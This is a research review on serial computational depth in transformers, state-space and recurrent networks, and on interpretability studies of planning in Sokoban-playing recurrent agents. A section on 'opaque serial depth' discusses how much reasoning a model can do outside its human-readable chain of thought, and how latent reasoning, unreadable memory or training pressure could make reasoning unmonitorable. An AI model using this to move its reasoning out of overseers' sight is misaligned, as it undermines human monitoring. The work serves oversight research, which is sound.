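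Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, used this to prove that S4 and Mamba can solve only problems in TC⁰, the same limit that applies to a transformer that answers in one pass. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, precision proportional to log *n*, and negligible rounding differences between the two ways of computing the state. It also needs *A* to be the same at every step, as in S4, or diagonal, as in Mamba. A diagonal matrix multiplies each entry of the state by its own number, without mixing entries. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) reaches similar limits while allowing far more bits per number. But *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* finds that state-space models and transformers cover different parts of TC⁰.

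If TC⁰ differs from NC¹, neither S4 nor Mamba can track five objects through an arbitrarily long list of shuffles. With four or fewer objects, there are shortcuts comparable to the one for tracking a light switch, where a model only has to count the presses and check whether the total is odd. Merrill and colleagues showed that following a chess game is as hard as the five-object task if each move is recorded only as the square a piece leaves and the square it enters.

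They also trained small networks on a version of the task and recorded how many layers each architecture needed to exceed 90% accuracy. One layer was enough for a nonlinear recurrent network at every length they tried. Transformers, S4 and Mamba all needed more layers as the sequences grew, although the two state-space models often needed fewer than the transformer.

A state-space model can avoid the limit in two ways. One is to apply a nonlinear function at every update, for example by keeping only the sign of each entry, which makes the model a true recurrent network. The terms no longer separate, because the network must compute the signs at one step before it can compute the next. Mamba also contains nonlinear functions, but it applies them to a layer's output rather than inside the update.

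The other way is to use a full matrix *A* that depends on the input and mixes the entries of the state. For a swap of cups 1 and 3, the model can then apply a matrix that exchanges entries 1 and 3, which no diagonal matrix can do. Merrill and colleagues built such a variant of S4, and it learned the five-object task with one layer. Its serial depth is still far smaller than the length of the text, because a computer can multiply the matrices in a tree, as with the rearrangements of the cups. A model can therefore track state that S4 and Mamba cannot, even if its serial depth does not grow by one step per token.

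Some newer designs are harder to classify. DeltaNets, a type of linear recurrent layer, appear in modified form in the open-weight model Kimi-K3. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a computer can evaluate them in parallel with a depth that grows as a power of the logarithm of the text length. This is more than Mamba needs but far less than one step per token. It is only an upper bound, so it does not show that DeltaNets can track the five objects.

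Designers have reason to prefer linear updates because they let the hardware process all the tokens at once, which makes training on long texts much faster. Nonlinear updates prevent this. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated in their 2022 paper that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. If so, the need to train at large scale has tended to favour models with short serial chains, whether or not their designers call them recurrent.

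### Counting the steps that nobody can read

The theorems describe how depth grows but give no number for an actual language model. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), at Google DeepMind, give one in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They wanted to know when a model has to write out some of its reasoning. If a task needs more serial steps than a single pass allows, part of the reasoning must appear in the chain of thought, where people can monitor it.

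Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no human-readable intermediate step. The paper defines it by treating the whole computation as a circuit and marking the readable points, such as the tokens of the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. Each gate performs one operation on two numbers, such as addition, or applies a function to one number. The depth is the longest path between marked points in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The circuit's size may be at most polynomial in the number of weights, because otherwise an enormous lookup table would give every network a low depth.

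Finding the shallowest circuit is generally infeasible, so the paper counts the steps in a known circuit and reports that count as an upper bound on the minimum. For example, the count is nine for a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, one to multiply and one to apply its activation function. The second takes four, because it must also add four numbers, which takes two rounds. The output takes three, one to multiply and two to add.

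The same method gives these bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, at the longest input each accepts:

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The length of the text hardly affects the result. For the smallest model, doubling it adds only eight steps.

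Other architectures behave very differently as they grow. Let *L* be the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens and *D* the width of the activations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive these growth rates, ignoring constant factors:

- A transformer grows as *L*(log *T* + log *D*), even if it writes a long chain of thought, because every written token is readable.
- A recurrent network grows as (*L* + *T*) log *D*.
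- A transformer with latent reasoning, which feeds its final activations back into its first layer instead of writing words, grows as *L* × *T*꜀ × (log *T* + log *D*), where *T*꜀ is the number of hidden reasoning steps.
- A model that can read and rewrite an unreadable memory between uses has no bound in these terms, since each use can build on the last.
- A text diffusion model, which revises a whole draft repeatedly, has the depth of one pass if people can read the intermediate drafts.

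Latent reasoning allows a much longer path than an ordinary recurrent network because the numbers of layers and steps are multiplied rather than added. In an ordinary recurrent network, information moves up through the layers or forward to the next token, but never back down. With 26 layers and 1,000 tokens, the longest path has about 1,026 moves. Latent reasoning returns to the first layer after every step, so 1,000 hidden steps allow a path through 26,000 layers. The formula for recurrent networks gives only an upper bound, and for linear ones such as Mamba, the parallel method gives a much lower figure.

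Brown-Cohen and colleagues also conclude that mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their weights for each token, probably have less opaque depth than dense models. Their automatic calculator gave an opaque depth of 4,096 for one such model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense model that uses a similar number of weights per token. But the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and an input of 512 tokens, while Gemma had 48 layers and an input of its maximum length. The difference per layer is smaller, at about 146 versus 235. The models also differ in width, and a single pair can't isolate the effect of the experts.

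### A stricter rule for what counts as readable

Sheffield and colleagues, mostly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, use the same basic idea but define more precisely which steps count as readable. The model must have learned to produce those steps by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images. Its developers must not have added outputs that have no meaning to people, or changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. Training must also not send gradients back through these steps, because that could turn them into a code that people can't read.

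Developers can apply this rule before they train a model. But under this rule, a chain of thought still counts as readable even if ordinary reinforcement learning later makes it unintelligible. The two papers also disagree about "soft" tokens, which blend several possible words in proportion to their probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider them interpretable because they still consist of words. Sheffield and colleagues count them as opaque, so a sequence of 1,000 multiplies the depth of a pass by 1,000.

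The methods of counting also differ. Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values and allow at most 10²⁶ gates. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, they count 73 steps in each of the 22 layers that attend to a window of 512 tokens, 79 in each of the 4 layers that attend to the whole text, and 32 for the output. The total is 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues obtained for the same model. The count is lower because Sheffield and colleagues' newer method merges neighbouring operations, packs two 16-bit numbers into one value and computes normalising factors alongside other work. Figures from the two methods are therefore hardly comparable.

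Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open-weight models closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. No open model that reasons in written text has a depth above 17,000. Depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of active weights. Combined with an estimate that training compute grows fivefold each year, this implies that depth grows about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. OpenAI's chief scientist has also publicly claimed that the depth of GPT-6 Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A switch to latent reasoning could produce a far larger increase at once.

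DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an exception to the link between steps and layers. Each of its 61 layers runs a normalising routine twice, and each run adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200. The routine handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights, so it could hardly contain a planner. Sheffield and colleagues accept that counting these steps is a flaw in their definition.

The table compares the main architectures under the assumptions of the theorems.

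| Architecture | What lengthens the serial chain | Can it track five shuffled objects at any length? | Chain between readable steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, single pass | More layers | No, if TC⁰ differs from NC¹ | Roughly proportional to the number of layers |
| Transformer with chain of thought | Each written token | Yes, if the written steps grow in proportion to the input | About the same as for a single pass |
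| Linear recurrent model (S4, Mamba) | More layers; the updates add little | No, if TC⁰ differs from NC¹ | Moderately longer than a transformer's |
| Nonlinear recurrent network | Each input token | Yes, with one layer | Grows with the number of tokens |
| Looped transformer | Each round | Yes, if the rounds grow with the logarithm of the input length | Grows with the number of rounds |

### Room for an optimiser

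Depth limits restrict some kinds of optimisation much more than others. A network that scores 1,024 candidates side by side can find the best in ten rounds of pairwise comparison. Such a search needs little depth, but it soon needs an impossible width. With four possible moves at each turn, there are about a million plans of ten moves and a trillion plans of twenty. A search that uses early results to decide where to look next examines far fewer plans, but needs more steps in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a classic result that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning when actions have uncertain outcomes. This suggests that a single pass can do only limited planning.

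A network can carry out a long chain of steps without optimising. The one-layer recurrent network that tracks the cups, for example, applies a fixed rule at each swap and never compares alternatives.

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that gradient descent will find them. In experiments with finite-state machines, Merrill and Sabharwal found that the depth transformers needed to train successfully closely matched the theory. Merrill and colleagues tested a second tracking task, which has as many possible states as the five-object task but can be solved by a circuit of constant depth. Transformers, S4 and Mamba still needed more layers for longer sequences, either because these architectures cannot express the constant-depth solution or because training failed to find it. The networks in these experiments also had to track state exactly to succeed, so the results don't show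 whether a network with enough steps to run a search would learn to do so when a good heuristic was available.

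## Which architectures learn to solve puzzles that call for planning?

Sokoban suits this question because rules of thumb solve many of its levels and fail on others. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) used Sokoban as its main test for comparing network architectures, and the later experiments in this section build on that work.

Their levels have four boxes and four targets on a ten-by-ten grid. A generator produced 900,000 levels for training and a separate set for testing, so an agent can't succeed by memorising solutions. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, and it loses 1 for each box it pushes off a target. Each step carries a small penalty, and an attempt ends after 120 steps.

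These rewards give an agent an incentive to be greedy. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns a point immediately, but that box may then block another, so the agent can no longer earn the 10 points. In one level that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, an agent pushed one box one square to the right, then pushed a second towards its target, which cut a third box off from its own target. The level was solvable if the agent moved the second box first.

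In Sokoban, the whole board is visible at every step, so an agent has no hidden facts to remember. If state carried between steps helps, the most likely reason is that it lets the agent continue an unfinished computation.

### The network with layers and ticks

Guez and colleagues called their network a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent layer with learned gates that control what it keeps in memory and what it overwrites. In a ConvLSTM, the memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square. The layer updates each square from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board, so information travels one square per update, like the marks in the maze example. But the network also computes summaries of the whole board and feeds them back to every square.

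DRC(*D*, *N*) has *D* of these layers in a stack and runs the stack for *N* ticks before each move. If *i* is the encoded picture of the board, *s* the stored state and *f* one pass through the stack, then the state after a move with three ticks is

*sₜ* = *f*(*f*(*f*(*sₜ₋₁*, *iₜ*), *iₜ*), *iₜ*)

Each layer in the stack has its own weights, which are reused at every tick. The top layer's output goes back to the bottom layer at the next tick. The state also lasts from one move to the next, so even DRC(1,1), with one layer and one tick, is a recurrent network. After the last tick, a fully connected layer takes input from the whole board and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward.

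Guez and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning. As it plays levels, it predicts how much reward it will collect, and gradient descent raises the probability of moves that led to more reward than it predicted. The network gets no model of the game, example solutions or search procedure, so any search it does was learned in training.

### How the architectures compared

The table shows the share of test levels that four of the networks each solved, from the easiest of three sets. A ResNet is a deep feedforward network in which each block adds a correction to its input, and a CNN is a plainer feedforward network of convolutional layers. The flat LSTM has three layers and three ticks, like DRC(3,3), but it compresses the board into a list of 200 numbers instead of keeping a grid.

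| Network | State across moves | Ticks per move | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Yes | 3 | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | No | 1 | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | No | 1 | 25% | 92% |
| Flat LSTM(3,3) | Yes | 3 | 5% | 74% |

The DRC learned much faster than the others, but with enough training the ResNet, which has no state, nearly caught up on these levels. The flat LSTM had both state and ticks and still did worse than either feedforward network. So a network can solve most easy levels without memory or repetition, and having both doesn't guarantee that it will play well.

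Guez and colleagues also tested three designs with built-in planning, which solved between 56% and 84% of levels after a billion steps. A later agent, described in *Thinker* (2023), learns a model of the game and can try out moves in it before acting. It solved 88% of levels after 20 million steps, compared with 80% for the DRC. After 50 million steps, the figures were 95% and 93%. The explicit model thus gave only a modest advantage over a network that had to develop its own method.

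The DRC's lead over the ResNet is larger on harder levels. When Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the comparison with two billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99.3% of the easy levels and the ResNet solved 97.9%. On medium levels, the figures were 76.6% and 59.4%. The DRC had already reached 66.6% on medium levels after 500 million steps, a score the ResNet never reached in all two billion.

The number of weights doesn't explain this advantage, since the ResNet in the replication had 3.07 million and the DRC had 1.29 million. The original paper lists 52.6 million for its ResNet, but its authors told Taufeeque and colleagues that some of the published counts were typos.

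The way Guez and colleagues chose the medium levels may explain part of this result, however. They trained a DRC(1,1) whose state they reset at every step, and kept only the levels it failed to solve in ten attempts. The medium set is therefore not a neutral test of whether state helps, because it contains only levels that one network without lasting state could not solve. That network may also have failed because it had a single layer, in which case the selection should not put the ResNet at a disadvantage.

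### Signs of planning in behaviour

Guez and colleagues judged whether a network was planning by its behaviour rather than its internal mechanism. They expected a planner to cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from limited data and make good use of extra time. By this standard, a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly could also count as planning.

To test learning from limited data, Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and the smaller DRC(1,1) on only 10,000 levels. DRC(3,3)'s success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels, while DRC(1,1)'s was 33.5 points lower. When they raised the number of boxes from four to seven, DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by 3.5% and DRC(1,1)'s by 18.5%.

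Memorising the training levels would produce the opposite pattern, with the larger network losing more on new levels. Either a general method for working out solutions or better heuristics could explain the result. The comparison also doesn't show which feature of the larger network was responsible, because DRC(3,3) has more layers, more ticks, about 300,000 more weights and about three times the computation. Both networks carry state from move to move, so the comparison doesn't show whether doing so helps.

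Guez and colleagues gave trained agents up to ten thinking steps at the start of each medium level. The DRC networks solved about 5% more levels, while a flat LSTM with one layer and one tick did not improve. Having only one tick can't explain this difference, because DRC(1,1), which also has one tick, benefits from thinking steps too, as Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed. The DRC's grid-shaped memory is a more plausible explanation, although the flat LSTM was also a much weaker player and may have had no useful computation to extend.

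This test doesn't work on a feedforward network, because the network computes the same answer every time it is given the same board. The thinking-step result therefore doesn't show that a feedforward network chooses its moves by a different kind of process.

### What the ticks contributed

Guez and colleagues also varied the numbers of layers and ticks. DRC(3,3), DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) all apply nine layers in sequence before each move, but differ in how many of those layers have their own weights.

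DRC(1,9), which repeats a single layer nine times, did worse than DRC(3,3). DRC(9,1), which has nine separate layers and no repetition within a move, learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but ended with similar performance on easy puzzles. When trained on medium levels, DRC(9,1) again started behind DRC(3,3) but finished ahead after a billion steps, with 94% against 91.5%.

Repeating layers within a move therefore seems to speed up learning, but it isn't needed for the final result. This fits the earlier point about reachability, and with enough training the stack can use its extra weights. We can't tell from the scores whether those weights encode a better search or better heuristics.

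DRC(9,1) also solved 80% of a third, hard set of levels. A hand-written tree search guided by a smaller network, DRC(1,1), solved 94% of them, but it took 10 hours, while DRC(9,1) took less than 48 minutes.

These variants can't show whether carrying state from one move to the next helps, because all of them do it. The closest test in the 2019 paper is the DRC(1,1) used to produce the medium levels. With its state reset at every step, it still solved about 95% of easy levels. The paper mentions this only in an appendix on how the levels were made and gives no matching run without the resets.

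### Removing the state

In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison between networks that carry their state from move to move and networks that reset it each time. They trained ConvLSTM networks on Sokoban for 50 million steps, with one pass through the layers per move. They varied the number of layers from 1 to 16, and adjusted the layers' width and the number of parallel modules in each to keep the computation per move roughly equal.

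The table shows the share of 1,000 easy test levels that the networks solved, averaged over three training runs, for the smallest and largest of three computation budgets.

| Layers | Small budget, state carried | Small budget, state reset | Large budget, state carried | Large budget, state reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 3.2% | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 91.9% | 30.5% | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 92.7% | 59.6% | 98.7% | 78.5% |
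| 8 | 86.1% | 74.6% | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 79.0% | 73.2% | 88.6% | 93.0% |

With one layer, networks with state solved most levels, while those without it solved almost none. With eight layers and a large budget, state raised the share of levels solved by less than four percentage points. With sixteen layers, the networks without state did better, although the results of those with state varied a lot between runs.

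This pattern suggests that keeping state helped mainly by giving the network more sequential steps. A one-layer network that keeps its state has applied its layer ten times by the tenth move, and the earlier work is still useful because the board changes little between moves. A deep network can do as many steps before its first move. Probe results from two of the recurrent networks fit this explanation. The two-layer network started with a less complete plan than the four-layer one and caught up within a few moves.

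Depth did not fully make up for a lack of state. The best recurrent network still beat the best network without state at every budget, by 18 percentage points at the smallest and about 6 at the largest. But 50 million steps is a short training run for Sokoban, and deep networks without state might have closed more of the gap with longer training. In the 2019 results, the ResNet trailed the DRC by 66 points after 20 million steps and by only 3 after a billion.

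Anokhin and colleagues considered two other reasons for caution. One is that a ConvLSTM's memory gates are useless when its state is always reset, which could disadvantage the networks without state. They repeated the comparison with a simpler layer, whose recurrent version adds only one connection from the previous move's final output, and again found that recurrent networks needed fewer layers. The other is that their training method traces errors back through a limited number of moves, which may make deep recurrent networks harder to train. This could explain why the recurrent networks got worse at sixteen layers.

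The near-total failure of the one-layer networks without state seems to contradict the 95% that Guez and colleagues reported for theirs. The difference may come from the part of the network that chooses the move. In the 2019 design, a fully connected layer takes each square as a separate input, and in the replication by Taufeeque and colleagues this layer holds about 820,000 of DRC(1,1)'s 990,000 weights. The 2026 networks first pool all the squares, which discards much of the layout. The earlier network may also have trained for much longer. Neither paper tests these explanations, but the two designs show that networks with "one layer" can do very different amounts of computation.

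Anokhin and colleagues found that carried-over state can also substitute for layers in language modelling. A recurrent transformer with two layers predicted the next piece of text about as well as an ordinary one with sixteen. Predicting text does not obviously call for search, so the similar result in Sokoban is evidence that networks use carried-over computation, but only weak evidence that they use it to compare plans.

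The possible causes of good play differ in how well these experiments isolate them:

| Possible cause | Most direct comparison | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| State across moves | Carried against reset state, in Anokhin and colleagues | The total number of sequential steps, which builds up over moves |
| Ticks | DRC(3,3) against DRC(9,1) | The number of separate weights |
| Number of weights | DRC(3,3) against DRC(1,9) | How many different layers the stack has |
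| Layers per move | 1 to 16 layers, in Anokhin and colleagues | The width of each layer and the number of parallel modules |
| Computation | Three budgets, in Anokhin and colleagues | The number of weights |
| Spatial layout | DRC(3,3) against the flat LSTM(3,3) | How far the network compresses the board |

In the 2019 experiments, comparing DRC(1,1) with DRC(1,9) would best isolate the effect of ticks, because the two have the same number of weights. But extra ticks also add computation, and the paper discusses DRC(1,9) mainly in comparison with DRC(3,3).

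### Do the better players have readable plans?

If state leads a network to form plans, its activations should reveal what it will do next. Chung, Niekum and Krueger tested this on four kinds of Sokoban agent in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). Two of them, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly with a learned model of the game. The other two were DRC(3,3) and a feedforward convolutional network called IMPALA, after the algorithm that trained it. Chung and colleagues classed the DRC as an implicit planner and the feedforward network as a non-planner, judging by design and performance rather than by inspecting the networks.

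A separate network was trained to predict each agent's next five moves. A prediction counted as correct only if all five moves were right. Given only the current board and move, the network for MuZero was right about 40% of the time. This rose to 87% when it was also given the line of play that MuZero had explored most. Thinker's plans improved predictions of its moves by a similar amount.

The activations of the DRC and the feedforward network both improved the predictions only moderately. This counts against a sharp division between a recurrent network that stores plans and a feedforward one that only reacts. But the test may have been poorly suited to detecting the DRC's plan, since Bush and colleagues later found with probes that a DRC organises its plan by square, not by how many moves ahead each action lies.

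Chung and colleagues offered two explanations for the moderate gains. The activations might contain plans, or they might describe the board in a form the predictor can learn from more easily. Deciding between them requires examining what the activations represent and how the network uses them.

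## What has been found inside the recurrent planner and its non-recurrent counterpart?

Three papers examine whether the DRC's activations contain plans. Bush and colleagues probed a DRC(3,3) and changed its activations to see whether its behaviour changed accordingly. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) did the same with a separately trained DRC(3,3), and Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) traced many of the weights that produce the plan. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, is an author of all three papers, so they are not entirely independent.

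### Two questions about every square

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them, and they tested each of these separately. They used probes to check whether the network contains plans, observed how the plans develop from tick to tick, and used interventions to test whether the plans affect behaviour.

For every square of the board, the probes had to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values are not visible on the board, because they depend on what the agent does in the rest of the episode.

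Each probe predicted a property of one square from only the 32 numbers that one layer's memory holds for that square. Adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved the predictions, although including the neighbours greatly improved the baseline probes that read the raw board. The network therefore stores this information about each square at that square's position.

When the answers are drawn as arrows over the whole board, they form connected routes from particular boxes to particular targets. These routes often show the complete solution early in an episode. They also contain mistakes, mostly about where the agent will walk when it isn't pushing a box, and the network later corrects nearly all of them. Bush and colleagues infer that the agent mainly plans the pushes and adds walking where necessary.

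### How a plan grows

The arrows appear gradually. Some routes grow forward from a box, others grow backward from a target, and several can grow during the same tick. When a forward piece and a backward piece meet, the box has a complete route. Bush and colleagues call this parallel bidirectional search. It suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start.

The plans also change in ways that suggest evaluation. In one hand-made level, the arrows first led a box down a corridor to a nearby target. That push would have blocked the corridor and stopped the agent from getting behind the box or reaching another box further on. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that avoided the corridor replaced those arrows. In another level, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target. One of the boxes could reach only that target, and the arrows for the other box then switched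 to a free one.

These are selected examples, but Bush and colleagues also measured the improvement over 1,000 episodes. They made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and compared the stored plan after each tick with what the agent later did. The match improved over the 15 ticks in all three layers.

Another test used levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor with another box and target at its far end. If the agent plans backward from the far end, its plan has to reach the entrance before the agent moves to avoid this mistake, so longer corridors should need more thinking time. They did. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two steps when it was 10 squares long and three when it was 14. A fixed rule for recognising blocked corridors would not obviously need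 more time for longer ones.

### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. The routes were for the agent itself in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the network's memory at squares along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

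The baseline used the same interventions, but with vectors of similar size taken from probes with random weights. The table gives success rates averaged over five probes, with 200 levels of each type.

| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
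| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Most of the random baselines were far from zero, and for the agent's route they varied greatly from probe to probe. This is probably because each level offers only two routes, so a disturbance along the short one can be enough to divert the agent to the other. The trained probes did much better in most cases, but their advantage for box routes in the first layer was fairly modest.

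Bush and colleagues also used interventions to improve play. They collected 200 blocked-corridor levels that the agent never solved without thinking time, but mostly solved when given it. When the researchers wrote in the arrow that a longer search would have produced, such as a step into the corridor entrance, the agent solved levels that it otherwise failed. This is stronger evidence than making an agent play badly, because random damage rarely produces the right solution.

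Hand-made levels with two routes are unusual, so Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) intervened on about 24,000 data points from the hard set. Changing the planned direction of a push changed the actual push 49.3% of the time. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping a box. The second criterion is lenient, but the first figure includes many attempts to force a ruinous move. When the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually replaced it with a better one.

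The probe for the agent's own steps had much less influence, at 7.1% on average and 20.7% in the best case. This is consistent with the idea that the network plans the pushes first. Its plans for boxes also reach far ahead, since a probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

### Plans, thinking time and pacing

During training, the stored plans and the benefit from thinking steps appear together. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent after every million steps of the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how accurately probes could read the plan and how many more of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved when given five thinking steps than when given none. The two measures correlated strongly, and the benefit became reliable only once the final layer contained a well-formed plan. Many abilities improve early in training, so the correlation would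 be weak evidence by itself, but it is more convincing alongside the interventions.

The DRC also gains time to plan by moving in cycles without touching a box, despite the small penalty for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 cycles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps, when a wrong push can do the most damage.

Plans were unusually poor when a cycle began. On hard levels, the stored plan had an F1 score of about 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes without a cycle. F1 penalises both missed and false predictions and reaches 100% for a perfect plan. The plan's score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points outside them.

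If the agent paces to gain time, giving it time should reduce the pacing. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced individual cycles with an equal number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new agents that could wait, with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving. These agents waited more, but the total number of steps spent in cycles, including waiting, stayed roughly constant.

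Taufeeque and colleagues call most of this pacing deliberate. Training rewards the delay, but "deliberate" may be a stronger word than the evidence supports. A probe for whether the agent was currently in a cycle scored 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes, so the network does not seem to represent its own pacing clearly. A simple learned rule that delays a push until the plan for it is strong enough could produce the same behaviour.

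### How the network extends a route

In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan can be read directly from individual channels, with little need for probes. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board, and each of the network's three layers has 32 channels. Of these 96 channels, 20 record future pushes and 10 record the agent's future steps, each for a single direction. For example, a high value on a square in a channel for pushes to the right means that a box there will move right. Another 29 channels combine several directions. The researchers call all 59 "path channels".

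Take an empty row with a box in column 2 and a target in column 6. The box needs four pushes to the right, which start from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. In an idealised version of the network, the route forms as follows:

1. Filters that detect boxes and targets put a high value in the right-push channel at column 2, where the route starts, and at column 5, where the last push starts.
2. A forward filter copies the value from column 2 to column 3, while a backward filter copies the value from column 5 to column 4.
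3. The two pieces now meet, and the channel contains the whole route.

The paper calls the copying filters plan-extension kernels. Each calculates a square's new value from the previous values on and around that square. The filters contain part of a model of the game, since they encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right. The network learned the filters from reward alone.

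On their own, the same filters would extend the route past the target to column 6 and behind the box to column 1. Other parts of the network detect the box and the target and add negative values there, which cancel these extensions. A route can also turn, because some filters connect a channel for one direction to a channel for another. These filters have smaller weights, so routes tend to stay straight for as long as possible.

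On large boards, the values fade with distance. The DRC's output layer fits only boards of the training size, so researchers replaced it to run the network on larger ones. The network solved zigzag levels up to 15 squares across, and up to 25 after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the stored plan by 1.2. Larger factors could make the plans unstable. The method therefore works on boards larger than those used in training, but how far it reaches depends on the strength of the filters learned in training.

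### How it drops one route and chooses another

A wall produces a negative value in the path channel. The filters that extend a route also copy negative values, so the negative value spreads back along the route and weakens it. An alternative route that was previously weaker can eventually replace it.

In one large level, the backward route from the target reached a fork where it could continue straight or turn. The straight branch was stronger at first, but it led into a wall. Negative values then spread back towards the fork and weakened the straight branch, while the other branch grew until it met the route from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the plan ran through the wall.

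They repeated this test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold pushes more than about ten steps ahead, and in 48.9% for channels that hold nearer pushes. Negative values also have other uses in the nearer-push channels, including choosing between routes.

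The network makes that choice through competition between the near-term channels for different directions. On each square, these channels inhibit one another, so the direction with the highest value suppresses the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this in a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going right and then down or down and then right. Both routes started with similar strength, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had removed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes remained.

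The channels for distant pushes are not part of this competition. The plan can therefore include pushing one box rightward through a square now and another box down through it later. The later push moves into a near-term channel once the earlier push is over.

Other filters copy the planned pushes into the channels for the agent's steps, shifted by one square because the agent must stand behind a box to push it. A final group of channels picks out the next move. Overwriting one set of these channels changed the agent's move as intended in 99.7% of cases, and overwriting the channels for pushes did so in 86.3%.

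The same kinds of path channels and extension filters appeared in four more DRC(3,3) networks that the researchers trained from different random starting points, and most of these networks also had the competition between directions. In the main network, the competition had formed after about 19 million of 2 billion training steps. The explanation is still incomplete because the researchers could not interpret 21 channels and do not know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Small changes to an obstacle also sometimes alter the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

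### Planners with fewer ticks or no state

These findings all concern DRC(3,3), but Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, in DRC(1,9) and in DRC(9,1), which has only one tick per move. Multiple ticks per move are therefore not necessary for planning. Of these networks, only the ResNet carries no state between moves, so only its results help show whether a network can plan without state.

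Taufeeque and colleagues give numbers for a ResNet and for the smallest DRC:

| Network | F1 score of the probe for pushes | Change in the plan over successive steps | Early cycles removed by thinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 86.4%, on hard levels | Improves | About 75% |
| DRC(1,1) | 72.3%, on medium levels | Improves | More than 60% |
| ResNet | 84.5%, on medium levels | No improvement | Does not apply |

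The plan in DRC(1,1) was fairly accurate for the next few pushes but less so for distant ones. The ResNet's activations predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy, even though it had no memory of earlier moves. When the researchers trained a separate probe for each layer, the scores improved through the early and middle layers and reached 63.9%. The ResNet therefore also seems to refine a plan, but from layer to layer within a single pass.

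The non-recurrent network discards its plan after each move and has to compute it again from the new board, so its plans are no better after several moves than at the start. The recurrent planner, a DRC, begins with a poorer plan but keeps working on it.

The number of sequential steps may explain why the ResNet can do this. Its nine blocks have three convolutions each, so it performs 27 in sequence before every move. DRC(3,3) applies nine recurrent layers per move, so it needs three moves, or two thinking steps and a move, to apply 27. The two kinds of layer are not equivalent, but the ResNet has enough layers to extend a route many times before it acts.

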